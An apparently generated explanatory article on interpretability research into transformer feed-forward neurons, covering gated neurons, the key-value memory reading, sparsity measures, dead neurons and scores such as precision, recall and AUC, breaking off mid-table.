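# Concept-like neurons in transformer feed-forward layers: how they are measured and what the measurements show

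## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what would make it concept-like?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary. Most of the network's computation happens in two kinds of component. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward layer (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that these layers contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

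Researchers disagree about whether a single neuron can stand for a concept that a person could name. The answer determines whether they can study a network by examining its neurons or must first find some other set of units. Much of the field has spent the past few years building tools to find such units.

### From the residual stream to a neuron

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, a list of d numbers (1,024 of them in the model that Geva and colleagues studied). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is just a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

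rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers say a component "reads from" the residual stream when it takes a dot product with the vector, and "writes to" the stream when it adds something to the vector.

A feed-forward layer expands the d numbers into a wider list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down to d numbers. A neuron is one entry of the wide list, taken after the nonlinearity. For a plain neuron the formula is

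a = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the residual stream at one token position (after a normalisation step that rescales it), w is the neuron's input direction, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the nonlinearity. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a·v to the residual stream, where v is its output direction. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant vector in some models.

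Suppose a toy residual stream is x = (2, −1, 0.5), with no normalisation, and a neuron has input weights w = (1, −1, 2), bias b = −2 and output weights v = (0, 0.5, −1). The dot product w·x is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Adding the bias gives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the activation is a = 2. The neuron adds 2v = (0, 1, −2), which changes the residual stream to (2, 0, −1.5). If the input is (−1, 1, 0) instead, the dot product is −2 and adding the bias gives −4. ReLU turns this into zero, so the neuron adds nothing. The bias sets a threshold, and this neuron changes the residual stream only when the dot product is above 2.

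Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent open models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the input and multiply them:

a = σ(g·x)(u·x)

The vector g is the gate direction and u is the linear input direction, so a gated neuron has two input directions instead of one. The function σ is usually Swish, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which resembles ReLU but is smooth and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. For the same x and v, with g = (1, −1, 2) and u = (−1, 0, 2), the gate reading is 4, which Swish turns into about 3.93, and the linear reading is −1. The activation is therefore about −3.93, and the neuron adds roughly (0, −1.96, 3.93), which points in the opposite direction to v.

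A plain ReLU neuron can't do this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that when the gate reading is strongly positive, the sign of the linear reading decides whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output direction. Some researchers therefore treat the neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, as separate units. When the gate reading is only slightly negative, the dip in Swish reverses the signs, and Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases of neurons for which this matters. They also note that flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so which pole is positive is an accident of training.

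### The layer as a memory

Geva and colleagues proposed the reading of the feed-forward layer that most later work on neurons starts from. Leaving out the biases, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is one neuron's input direction, and the matching row of V is its output direction. The feed-forward layer's formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory, an older neural-network component that compares a query with a set of keys and returns a weighted mixture of the values attached to them. The only difference is that the feed-forward layer doesn't normalise its weights to sum to one. On this reading, the input direction w is a key that detects a pattern, because w·x is large when the residual stream x points along w. The output direction is then the value that the layer writes when the pattern is present.

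To test whether neurons detect recognizable patterns, researchers ran a 16-layer model over its training text, drawn from Wikipedia, and collected the passages that most activated each sampled neuron. One neuron in layer 1 responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to passages that end partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron in the sample.

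A neuron's output direction can also be checked by multiplying it by the model's output embedding matrix, which ranks the whole vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each token. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "part". As the memory picture predicts, this value matched the neuron's key: "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most (as in "owing in large part").

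Such pairs are uncommon. Geva and colleagues checked how often a neuron's top-ranked token matched the next token in the passage that activated the neuron most. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in higher layers, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. The test is strict, since it requires one exact token out of roughly 270,000. It may also be the wrong test for the lower layers, where the residual stream need not yet be in the coordinates that the output matrix reads.

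The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the word "memory" is also misleading because it suggests that the layer looks up one entry. In at least about 68% of the examples tested, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any neuron in it.

A gated neuron has two keys instead of one, the gate direction and the linear input direction. Gerstner and Schütze found that in many neurons the two are nearly at right angles and yet seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking.

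### Why the neurons and not some other directions

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer is one coordinate axis of the layer's activation space. That space contains infinitely many other directions, so singling out the neurons requires a reason.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means the architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate, such as the 512th, to have a meaning of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, and it also applies to the residual stream. We can multiply the vectors by any invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, and the model will compute exactly the same outputs with different numbers in its coordinates.

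Inside the feed-forward layer, rotating the activations before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values before the nonlinearity are (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that affects the computation in this way a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. The preferred axes are lost once the activations pass through the output directions into the residual stream.

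Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned units treated the coordinates of the layer's output, rather than its activations, as the "neurons". They tested both in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by looking for circuits, the small sets of units that suffice for a task, for subject-verb agreement. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Whatever the cause, the gap is large enough that it is worth checking which numbers a study calls "neurons".

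A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether neurons line up with concepts, but Elhage and colleagues are explicit that it does not guarantee that they do. It also does not fix the scale of the activations. Doubling a gated neuron's u and halving its v doubles its activations without changing the model's output, so an activation of 3 in one neuron is not directly comparable to an activation of 3 in another. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) address this in one version of their method by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output direction.

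### Four requirements

"This neuron represents legal language" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest. A neuron that deserved the description without qualification would meet four requirements:

- It fires on the concept: where the text contains the concept, the activation is large.
- It stays quiet otherwise.
- It writes something related to the concept into the residual stream.
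- Changing its activation changes the model's output in the way the description leads one to expect.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This definition is natural for a plain ReLU neuron, but it leaves out all of a gated neuron's negative activations.

When a concept is rare, a neuron can fire on most instances of it and stay silent on most other tokens, yet still fire mainly on unrelated text. Suppose ten tokens in a sample of 10,000 belong to legal clauses, and a neuron fires on nine of them and on 91 of the other 9,990. It catches 90% of the concept and is silent on 99% of everything else, but 91 of its 100 firings have nothing to do with law. Someone who looked only at legal texts would call it a legal-language neuron, though a random sample of its firings would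 not support that label.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It may well fire reliably on Korean, but it isn't a Korean neuron, because it also responds to the other three. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to one concept.

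A neuron that activates on seemingly unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a gated neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John" with its negative pole, by subtracting its output direction. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates never mentions the name. The neuron has one clear effect on the output, but whether it is also inactive when its concept is absent depends on whether one accepts "places where John comes next" as the concept.

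A neuron can also meet the requirement about writing by opposing the concept it detects, since "related" can mean opposed. Gerstner and Schütze describe depletion neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and then remove it. In their running example, the direction represents the next-token guess "review", and the depletion neuron fires when that guess is present and weakens it. Judged by when it fires, this is a "review" neuron, but a researcher who increased its activation to make the model predict "review" more often would have the opposite effect.

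To test how a neuron affects the output, researchers have to intervene on it, usually by ablation, which replaces its activation with zero or with its average over some body of text. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state that it never enters in normal use. Researchers often measure the effect with the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the ablation. This is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If an ablation changes the probability of "are" from 0.9 to 0.5 and that of "is" from 0.1 to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. A large divergence shows only that the neuron affected the output, so researchers also have to look at which tokens became more or less likely to tell whether the change was the expected one.

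A neuron can also meet every other requirement and have almost no effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap report that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If ablating a neuron has no visible effect, the description of that neuron may be wrong, or other neurons may serve the same function.

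All four requirements lean on the word "concept", which is the loosest part of the business. Feldhus and Kopf use it for a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent, and their examples run from words beginning with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. Elhage and colleagues prefer "feature", so as to leave room for properties that a model picks up and people don't yet understand. Their working definition is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that it is slightly circular, and it is an awkward definition to use when the point at issue is whether neurons represent features. ("Feature" has a second sense in this literature: a learned unit meant to capture such a property.)

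### What the dispute is about

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways that one of polysemanticity and superposition can occur without the other. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but there is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as features.

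Researchers who thought superposition was common built tools to get around it. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a model's activations with a few active units from a large dictionary, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those units. A transcoder is also trained separately, but it imitates the feed-forward layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Researchers hope that the units learned by both tools will be closer to monosemantic than the neurons are.

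Researchers now dispute how much of this detour is necessary. Feldhus and Kopf state the standard view in 2025, that superposition typically prevents individual neurons from corresponding to clean concepts. By then, Ye and colleagues had compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on a common set of benchmarks and found the neurons nearly as interpretable, and Arora and colleagues had found circuits of neurons as small as circuits of learned units. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in current models have one main meaning and that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. A technical companion from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and describes neurons as sparse, predictable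 and open to concise description. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his further concern that making sense of some of what a neuron does is far from guaranteeing a complete picture of it.

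## How often do neurons fire, and what does sparsity show?

Tigges and colleagues call neurons sparse, a word that covers two different measurements. Suppose we record a layer's activations in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. We measure lifetime sparsity down a column, as the share of tokens on which that neuron fires, and population sparsity along a row, as the share of the layer's neurons that fire on that token.

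Averaged over the whole table, the share of tokens on which a neuron fires equals the share of neurons that fire on a token, since both are the share of cells that are active. But very different firing patterns can produce the same average. With ten neurons and ten tokens, if one neuron fires on every token and the other nine never fire, each token activates 10% of the neurons. The same is true if each neuron fires on only one token, and that token is different for each neuron. Population sparsity is identical in the two cases, but in the first no neuron distinguishes any token from any other. The terms "lifetime sparsity" and "population sparsity" come from neuroscience. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

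### Four ways to score it

The simplest measure of lifetime sparsity is the firing rate, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active. The corresponding measure of population sparsity is the number of neurons active on one token, often written L0. Both need a rule for what counts as active and ignore how strongly a neuron fires.

The Treves–Rolls ratio, named after two neuroscientists, needs no such rule:

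ratio = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

For lifetime sparsity, r is one neuron's activation and the means are over tokens. For population sparsity, the means are over neurons for a single token. A lower ratio means a sparser response.

In a hypothetical example, three neurons are measured over the same ten tokens. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on every token, so its mean, mean square and ratio are all 1. Neuron B has an activation of 10 on the only token that refers to a court and zero elsewhere. Its mean is also 1, but its mean square is 10, so its ratio is 0.1. Neuron C has an activation of 10 on one arbitrary token and zero elsewhere, so its ratio is also 0.1. Like every other measure of sparsity, the formula uses only the list of activations, not the text, so it can't distinguish a possible court neuron from a neuron that fires for no identifiable reason.

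The ratio equals the firing rate for a neuron that is either off or on at one fixed strength. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the ratio, which is useful because the scale of a gated neuron's activations is arbitrary. Some researchers report one minus the ratio, so that a higher score means a sparser neuron. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* also divides the result by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, which gives neuron B a score of exactly 1.

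Neuroscientists designed the ratio for firing rates, which can't be negative. A gated neuron that alternates between +1 and −1 has a mean of zero and therefore a ratio of zero, the sparsest possible score, even though it is active on every token. Treating its two poles as separate units gives each a ratio of 0.5, which matches the half of the tokens on which each is active.

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in its tails. We take each activation's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power and average the results. Researchers usually then subtract three, as in *Sparse and Specific Coding during Information Transmission*, so that a normal distribution scores zero. Neuron B has a standard deviation of 3, and its one firing lies three standard deviations above the mean, so its kurtosis is about 5.1. Nearly all of that comes from a single token,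 because kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values. Neuron A's kurtosis is undefined because its activation never varies.

### Models with exact zeros

Sparsity is easiest to measure in models with ReLU neurons, because ReLU outputs exact zeros. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and tracked the share of nonzero activations. The share began at about 50%, because random weights produce roughly as many positive inputs to ReLU as negative ones. By the end of training, it had fallen to an average of 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. A token therefore activated about 80 neurons per layer on average, although the training objective did not reward sparsity.

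These figures cover all neurons together, so a few that are always active could have produced them. To rule this out, Li and colleagues measured each neuron's firing rate in a pretrained T5-Base over 409,600 token positions. In the first layer, a few neurons fired about half the time, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of tokens. Every neuron fired at some point, the least active on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four. Other layers looked similar.

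Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. But when the researchers widened the layers, the number of active neurons per token rose even though the percentage fell.

Exact zeros have returned in some recent models that use squared ReLU, which is zero wherever ReLU is. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, with at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text. In a 162-million-parameter model that they trained themselves, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82%. A token therefore activates about 7% of neurons in Nemotron-H and 18% in the smaller model, both well above the figure for T5-Base. The models differ in size, architecture and training, so the gap has no obvious single cause.

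The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens, which an average doesn't show. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU in place of Swish and a penalty on activations, which raised sparsity above 99%. Even in these models, the tokens with the most active neurons often had orders of magnitude more than the average token.

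### Dead neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that never fire, the extreme case of sparsity. They studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models over more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal text, forum posts and other material, and recorded only whether each neuron's activation was zero. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never fired.

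Essentially all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their remaining neurons also fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as particular words, which are few enough that many can have their own neuron in a large model. They suggest that later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons. In T5-Base, the middle layers were sparser than the first few and last few, so the split between halves may be particular to OPT.

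A "dead" neuron is one that never fired in a particular sample of text. A neuron that fires on one token in ten million would fire twice on average in a sample of 20 million tokens, but if firings are independent, there is about a 14% chance that it never fires. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their silent neurons could respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample, and argue that this would support their hypothesis of dedicated neurons even more strongly. That seems too strong, because a neuron nobody has seen fire is not evidence for any particular pattern. It may also be silent for a more ordinary reason. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative on all the training text receives no gradient, so training cannot directly revive it.

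Defining "dead" for units that are rarely exactly zero requires an activation threshold as well as a sample. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a learned unit dead if its largest absolute activation stays below a small cutoff for 10,000 training steps, or ten to fifty million tokens. The paper also tracks units silent within a single batch, but calls this measure noisy because it often marks units for rare features as dead.

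### When nothing is exactly zero

Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU. Swish is zero only when its input z is exactly zero, and at z = −4 it gives about −0.07. GELU, also common, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and at z = −4 it gives about −0.0001. Both approach zero for very negative inputs without reaching it. A gated neuron multiplies the function's output by its linear reading, so its activation is exactly zero only when one of those two factors is zero, which almost never happens except through rounding.

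A gated neuron can have a sizable activation even when its gate reading is negative, so the sign of the gate reading is not a reliable test of whether the neuron is off. For example, a gate reading of −4 and a linear reading of 10 give an activation of about −0.72. This is larger in magnitude than the activation of about 0.37 from a gate reading of 1 and a linear reading of 0.5.

Researchers therefore have to decide which activations to treat as zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules, all based on absolute values. Top-k keeps the k largest activations at each token. Top-p keeps the largest activations until they add up to a fraction p of the token's total. Max-p keeps every activation that is at least p times the largest.

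Suppose that, on one token, ten neurons have absolute activations of 10, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 20. If we count anything nonzero, all ten are active. Max-p with p = 0.05 keeps the six that reach 0.5. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the four largest, which add up to 18. Top-k with k = 2 keeps two. The same activations are therefore 0%, 40%, 60% or 80% sparse, depending on which rule and threshold we choose.

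Szatkowski and colleagues base the cutoff on the model's performance. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that a rule can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its score, averaged over nine benchmarks. Using top-p, they measured a critical sparsity of 52% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 74% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The versions of these models trained to follow instructions reached 62% and 84%. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, but not always. It was 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 61% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

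Top-p and top-k gave very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy, so the choice of rule matters less than how strict it is. The result depends a good deal on which values are zeroed. In Llama 3.1, critical sparsity fell from 52% to 28% when the researchers zeroed the gate's output instead of the neuron's activation.

Critical sparsity measures how much activity a model can lose before its benchmark scores drop, so it isn't quite a firing rate. An activation that doesn't affect those scores may still affect something else. Critical sparsity also varied considerably across benchmarks.

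*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses a much stricter cutoff. It treats the positive and negative poles of each gated neuron as separate units, then keeps roughly the 50 strongest units in a layer at each token. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has 10,240 neurons per layer, and so 20,480 poles. At the model's critical sparsity of 59%, about 4,200 neurons per layer stay active at a typical token, more than 80 times as many units as the stricter cutoff keeps. The pruned layers reproduce the model's predictions well only with a trained correction to their output.

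| Model | Source | What counts as active | Share active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Li and colleagues | Anything above zero | 2.7% of neurons |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Zhu and colleagues | Anything above zero | 7% of neurons |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Szatkowski and colleagues | What remains at critical sparsity | 48% of neurons |
| Gemma 3 4B | Szatkowski and colleagues | What remains at critical sparsity | 41% of neurons |
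| Gemma 3 4B | Shabalin and Piotrowski | The 50 strongest poles | 0.2% of poles |

Top-k also fixes population sparsity in advance. Every token activates exactly k units, so the average firing rate is k divided by the number of units, even in an untrained network. Sparsity is therefore no longer a finding about the neurons, although which neurons remain active on which tokens is still informative.

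### What a firing rate can rule out

A neuron that fires only on a particular concept can't fire much more often than the concept occurs. The hypothetical legal-language neuron fired on 1% of tokens, but legal clauses made up only 0.1%, so at most a tenth of its firings could have been on legal text. Sparsity can therefore be enough to rule out a label before anyone reads the text on which the neuron fired.

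This ceiling is low even for Li and colleagues' "lazy" neurons. In the T5 layer they examined, 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens. A concept that occurs at one token in 1,000 must account for less than a tenth of each of these neurons' firings. If every nonzero activation counts as firing, nearly all neurons in the layer fire too often to be clean detectors of a concept that rare.

Shabalin and Piotrowski partly tested whether weak activations are noise and only strong ones carry meaning, using an automated score for how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the learned units of a transcoder. When the researchers sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of the learned units. A strict cutoff therefore makes neurons look both sparser and cleaner, but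 it is less clear whether it removes noise or other meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski characterised only strong, sparse activations, though they suspect from informal checks that weak ones can be just as interpretable.

### Sparse neurons without a concept

The best evidence that sparsity can arise without concepts comes from training on random data. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which has the same kind of feed-forward layer, on images with random labels. In every layer, fewer than 10% of neurons were active. The same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. They then combined random pixels with random labels and never showed the model the same example twice, so it had nothing to learn or memorize. Some middle layers became denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, still far below the 50% active at the start of training.

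Li and colleagues suggest that the early steps of training produce much of the sparsity, regardless of the data. At the start, a neuron's output direction is random and unrelated to the correct answer, so its contribution increases the squared error on average, by an amount proportional to the square of its activation. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce the activations of active neurons. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified network, for both squared error and the usual loss for predicting labels. The proof covers only the first step, because after that the output directions are no longer independent of the answers.

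A low firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept, because we would expect a low rate whether or not it did. Sparse neurons in a language model may still have meaning, since training on real text could give a purpose to neurons that were going to be sparse anyway.

A neuron that activates strongly on a relevant prompt doesn't necessarily represent a single concept either. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found three neurons that respond to "red" but also to unrelated things, and none dedicated to "red" alone.

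### Busy neurons with a clear function

Some neurons fire often and have an obvious function. While looking for dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed other neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then searched for neurons whose firing depends on position, using 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code.

Voita and colleagues score each neuron by the mutual information between position and firing. At each position, they take the KL divergence between the neuron's chance of firing there and its chance of firing overall, then average over positions. A neuron that fires half the time regardless of position scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores about 0.69, using natural logarithms. They kept neurons that scored above 0.05.

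The clearest of these neurons are on throughout certain ranges of positions and off everywhere else, in all three kinds of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons together cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so. Their firing rates must therefore average at least 10%, which is higher than the rate of almost any neuron in the T5 layer. A researcher who kept only rarely firing neurons would miss them, even though their function is among the easiest to state.

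Larger OPT models track position less explicitly, and OPT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which most current models don't. But Shabalin and Piotrowski describe something similar in Gemma 3 4B. They examined eight learned units in layer 20 whose activity peaks at a particular number of characters into a line. That number helps a model predict where the line will break. Seven of the units closely followed the activity of a single neuron. These neurons respond to something that comes up in line after line, whatever the subject. Neurons that regulate the model's confidence in its next token are another candidate, because their function isn't tied to any topic either.

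## How is a neuron's activity scored against tokens and concepts?

To find out what a neuron responds to, which sparsity scores don't measure, researchers label the tokens in a sample of text and compare the labels with the neuron's activations. Labels for particular tokens are easy to produce, because a program only has to check whether the current token is, say, "court". Labels for concepts are harder to produce, because someone has to decide which passages count as legal language or use a proxy, such as whether the document came from a court.

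A neuron can do very well on one score and badly on another. We can run the hypothetical legal-language neuron, with the same firing rates as before, over a million tokens, 1,000 of them legal. Its activation is 1 on 900 of the legal tokens and 9,100 of the others, and 0 on the rest. Real neurons fire at many strengths, but with only two values we can work out every score by hand.

### Averages and correlations

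The simplest score is the neuron's mean activation on each token in the vocabulary. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used this score to check neurons that had seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. Most of them responded to anything connected with the sport, not only athletes, though the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond more to Canada than to hockey.

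An average doesn't show how the activation varies with context. The same paper describes a neuron in a 1-billion-parameter model that fires on "return" only in code written in Go, although many other programming languages use the word. Its mean activation on "return" would depend mostly on how much Go code the sample contained.

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) looked for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that depend on context. The method fixes the current token as "the" and estimates how the surrounding words would change each neuron's input. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with "favour" and "colour" shifting its input in the opposite direction from "favor" and "color". Ranking tokens by mean activation could easily miss part of this pattern, because the neuron's activation on "the" depends on the rest of the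 passage.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation follows a label across the whole sample. If the label is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) · √(β(1 − β)) / σ

Here μ₁ is the mean activation where the label is 1, μ₀ is the mean elsewhere, β is the share of tokens with label 1, and σ is the standard deviation of all activations. For the legal-language neuron, μ₁ is 0.9, μ₀ is about 0.009, β is 0.001 and σ is about 0.0995, so r is about 0.28. Like the Treves–Rolls ratio, r doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. But a handful of very large activations can dominate it. Also, a neuron that fires on every instance of a concept and nowhere else still scores below 1 if its firing strength varies.

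A related score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once we know the label. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculate it as

1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²] / σ²

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the activation on tokens with labels 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no label this is just r², or 8% for the legal-language neuron.

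The formula extends to the whole vocabulary if we replace the two groups with one group per token, which gives the share of variance explained by the current token. This share is 100% for any neuron whose activation depends only on the current token, even one that fires on unrelated words such as "Tuesday", "copper" and "because". A high share therefore shows that a neuron's activation depends mostly on the current token, but not that the neuron has a single meaning. Small samples also inflate the share. With 50,000 distinct tokens in a sample of a million, purely random activations would score about 5%.

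### Precision, recall and token detectors

If we pick a threshold above which a neuron counts as firing, we can treat it as a detector. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires, and precision is the share of its firings that fall on the concept:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)
precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of correct firings, FN is the number of occurrences the neuron misses, and FP is the number of firings on anything else. The legal-language neuron has 90% recall and 9% precision. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.16 for this neuron.

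Precision and recall can help show what is wrong with a label. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) read high recall with low precision as a sign that a neuron either has several meanings or represents something broader than the label. For example, one neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in certain other constructions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label. Another neuron, found by searching for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and the researchers warn against assuming that a model's categories will be familiar to people.

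Voita and colleagues also searched the OPT models for neurons that detect particular tokens, again counting any nonzero activation as a firing. They started with neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of firings. They counted a token as detected if the neuron fired on at least 95% of the token's occurrences, and kept a neuron only if its detected tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its firings. This test requires both high recall and high precision, and the legal-language neuron would fail on both.

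The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that pass. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different tokens, and together they cover more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues found the same pattern for phrases of two and three tokens, where the gap between large and small models is even wider.

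These detectors fire about as selectively as any neurons do. They are rare among the model's more than two million feed-forward neurons, and each detects only a word. They show that training can produce neurons dedicated to one thing, but they are weak evidence about what most neurons do.

### Scores that use every threshold

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a randomly chosen token with the concept than on a randomly chosen token without it, with ties counting as half:

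AUC = P(a₊ > a₋) + ½ P(a₊ = a₋)

A neuron with no relation to the concept has an AUC of 0.5. For the legal-language neuron, the first term is 0.9 × 0.991, or about 0.892. Ties have a probability of about 0.107, half of which (0.054) is added to the first term, so the AUC is about 0.95. The 9,100 false firings outnumber the correct ones by ten to one, but they barely lower the AUC because they are less than 1% of the 999,000 tokens without the concept.

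Average precision takes account of that. We lower the threshold step by step, from the strongest activation to the weakest, and average the precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

The legal-language neuron has only two steps. The first gives 0.9 × 0.09 and the second 0.1 × 0.001, for a total of about 0.08. A random ranking would score about 0.001, the frequency of the concept, so 0.08 is far better than chance but still poor. Average precision also depends on how strongly the neuron fires. If its 500 strongest activations were all on legal clauses, the score would be at least 0.5, even with the same number of false firings.

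Most of these scores change with the sample. Researchers often test neurons on samples in which the concept is far more common than in ordinary text, because they would otherwise need an enormous amount of text to find enough examples. The table compares the neuron's scores on the million tokens with its scores on a balanced sample of 1,000 legal and 1,000 non-legal tokens, assuming that it fires at the same rate on each kind of token in both samples. In the balanced sample, it would fire on only about nine non-legal tokens.

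| Score | A million tokens of text | Balanced sample of 2,000 tokens |
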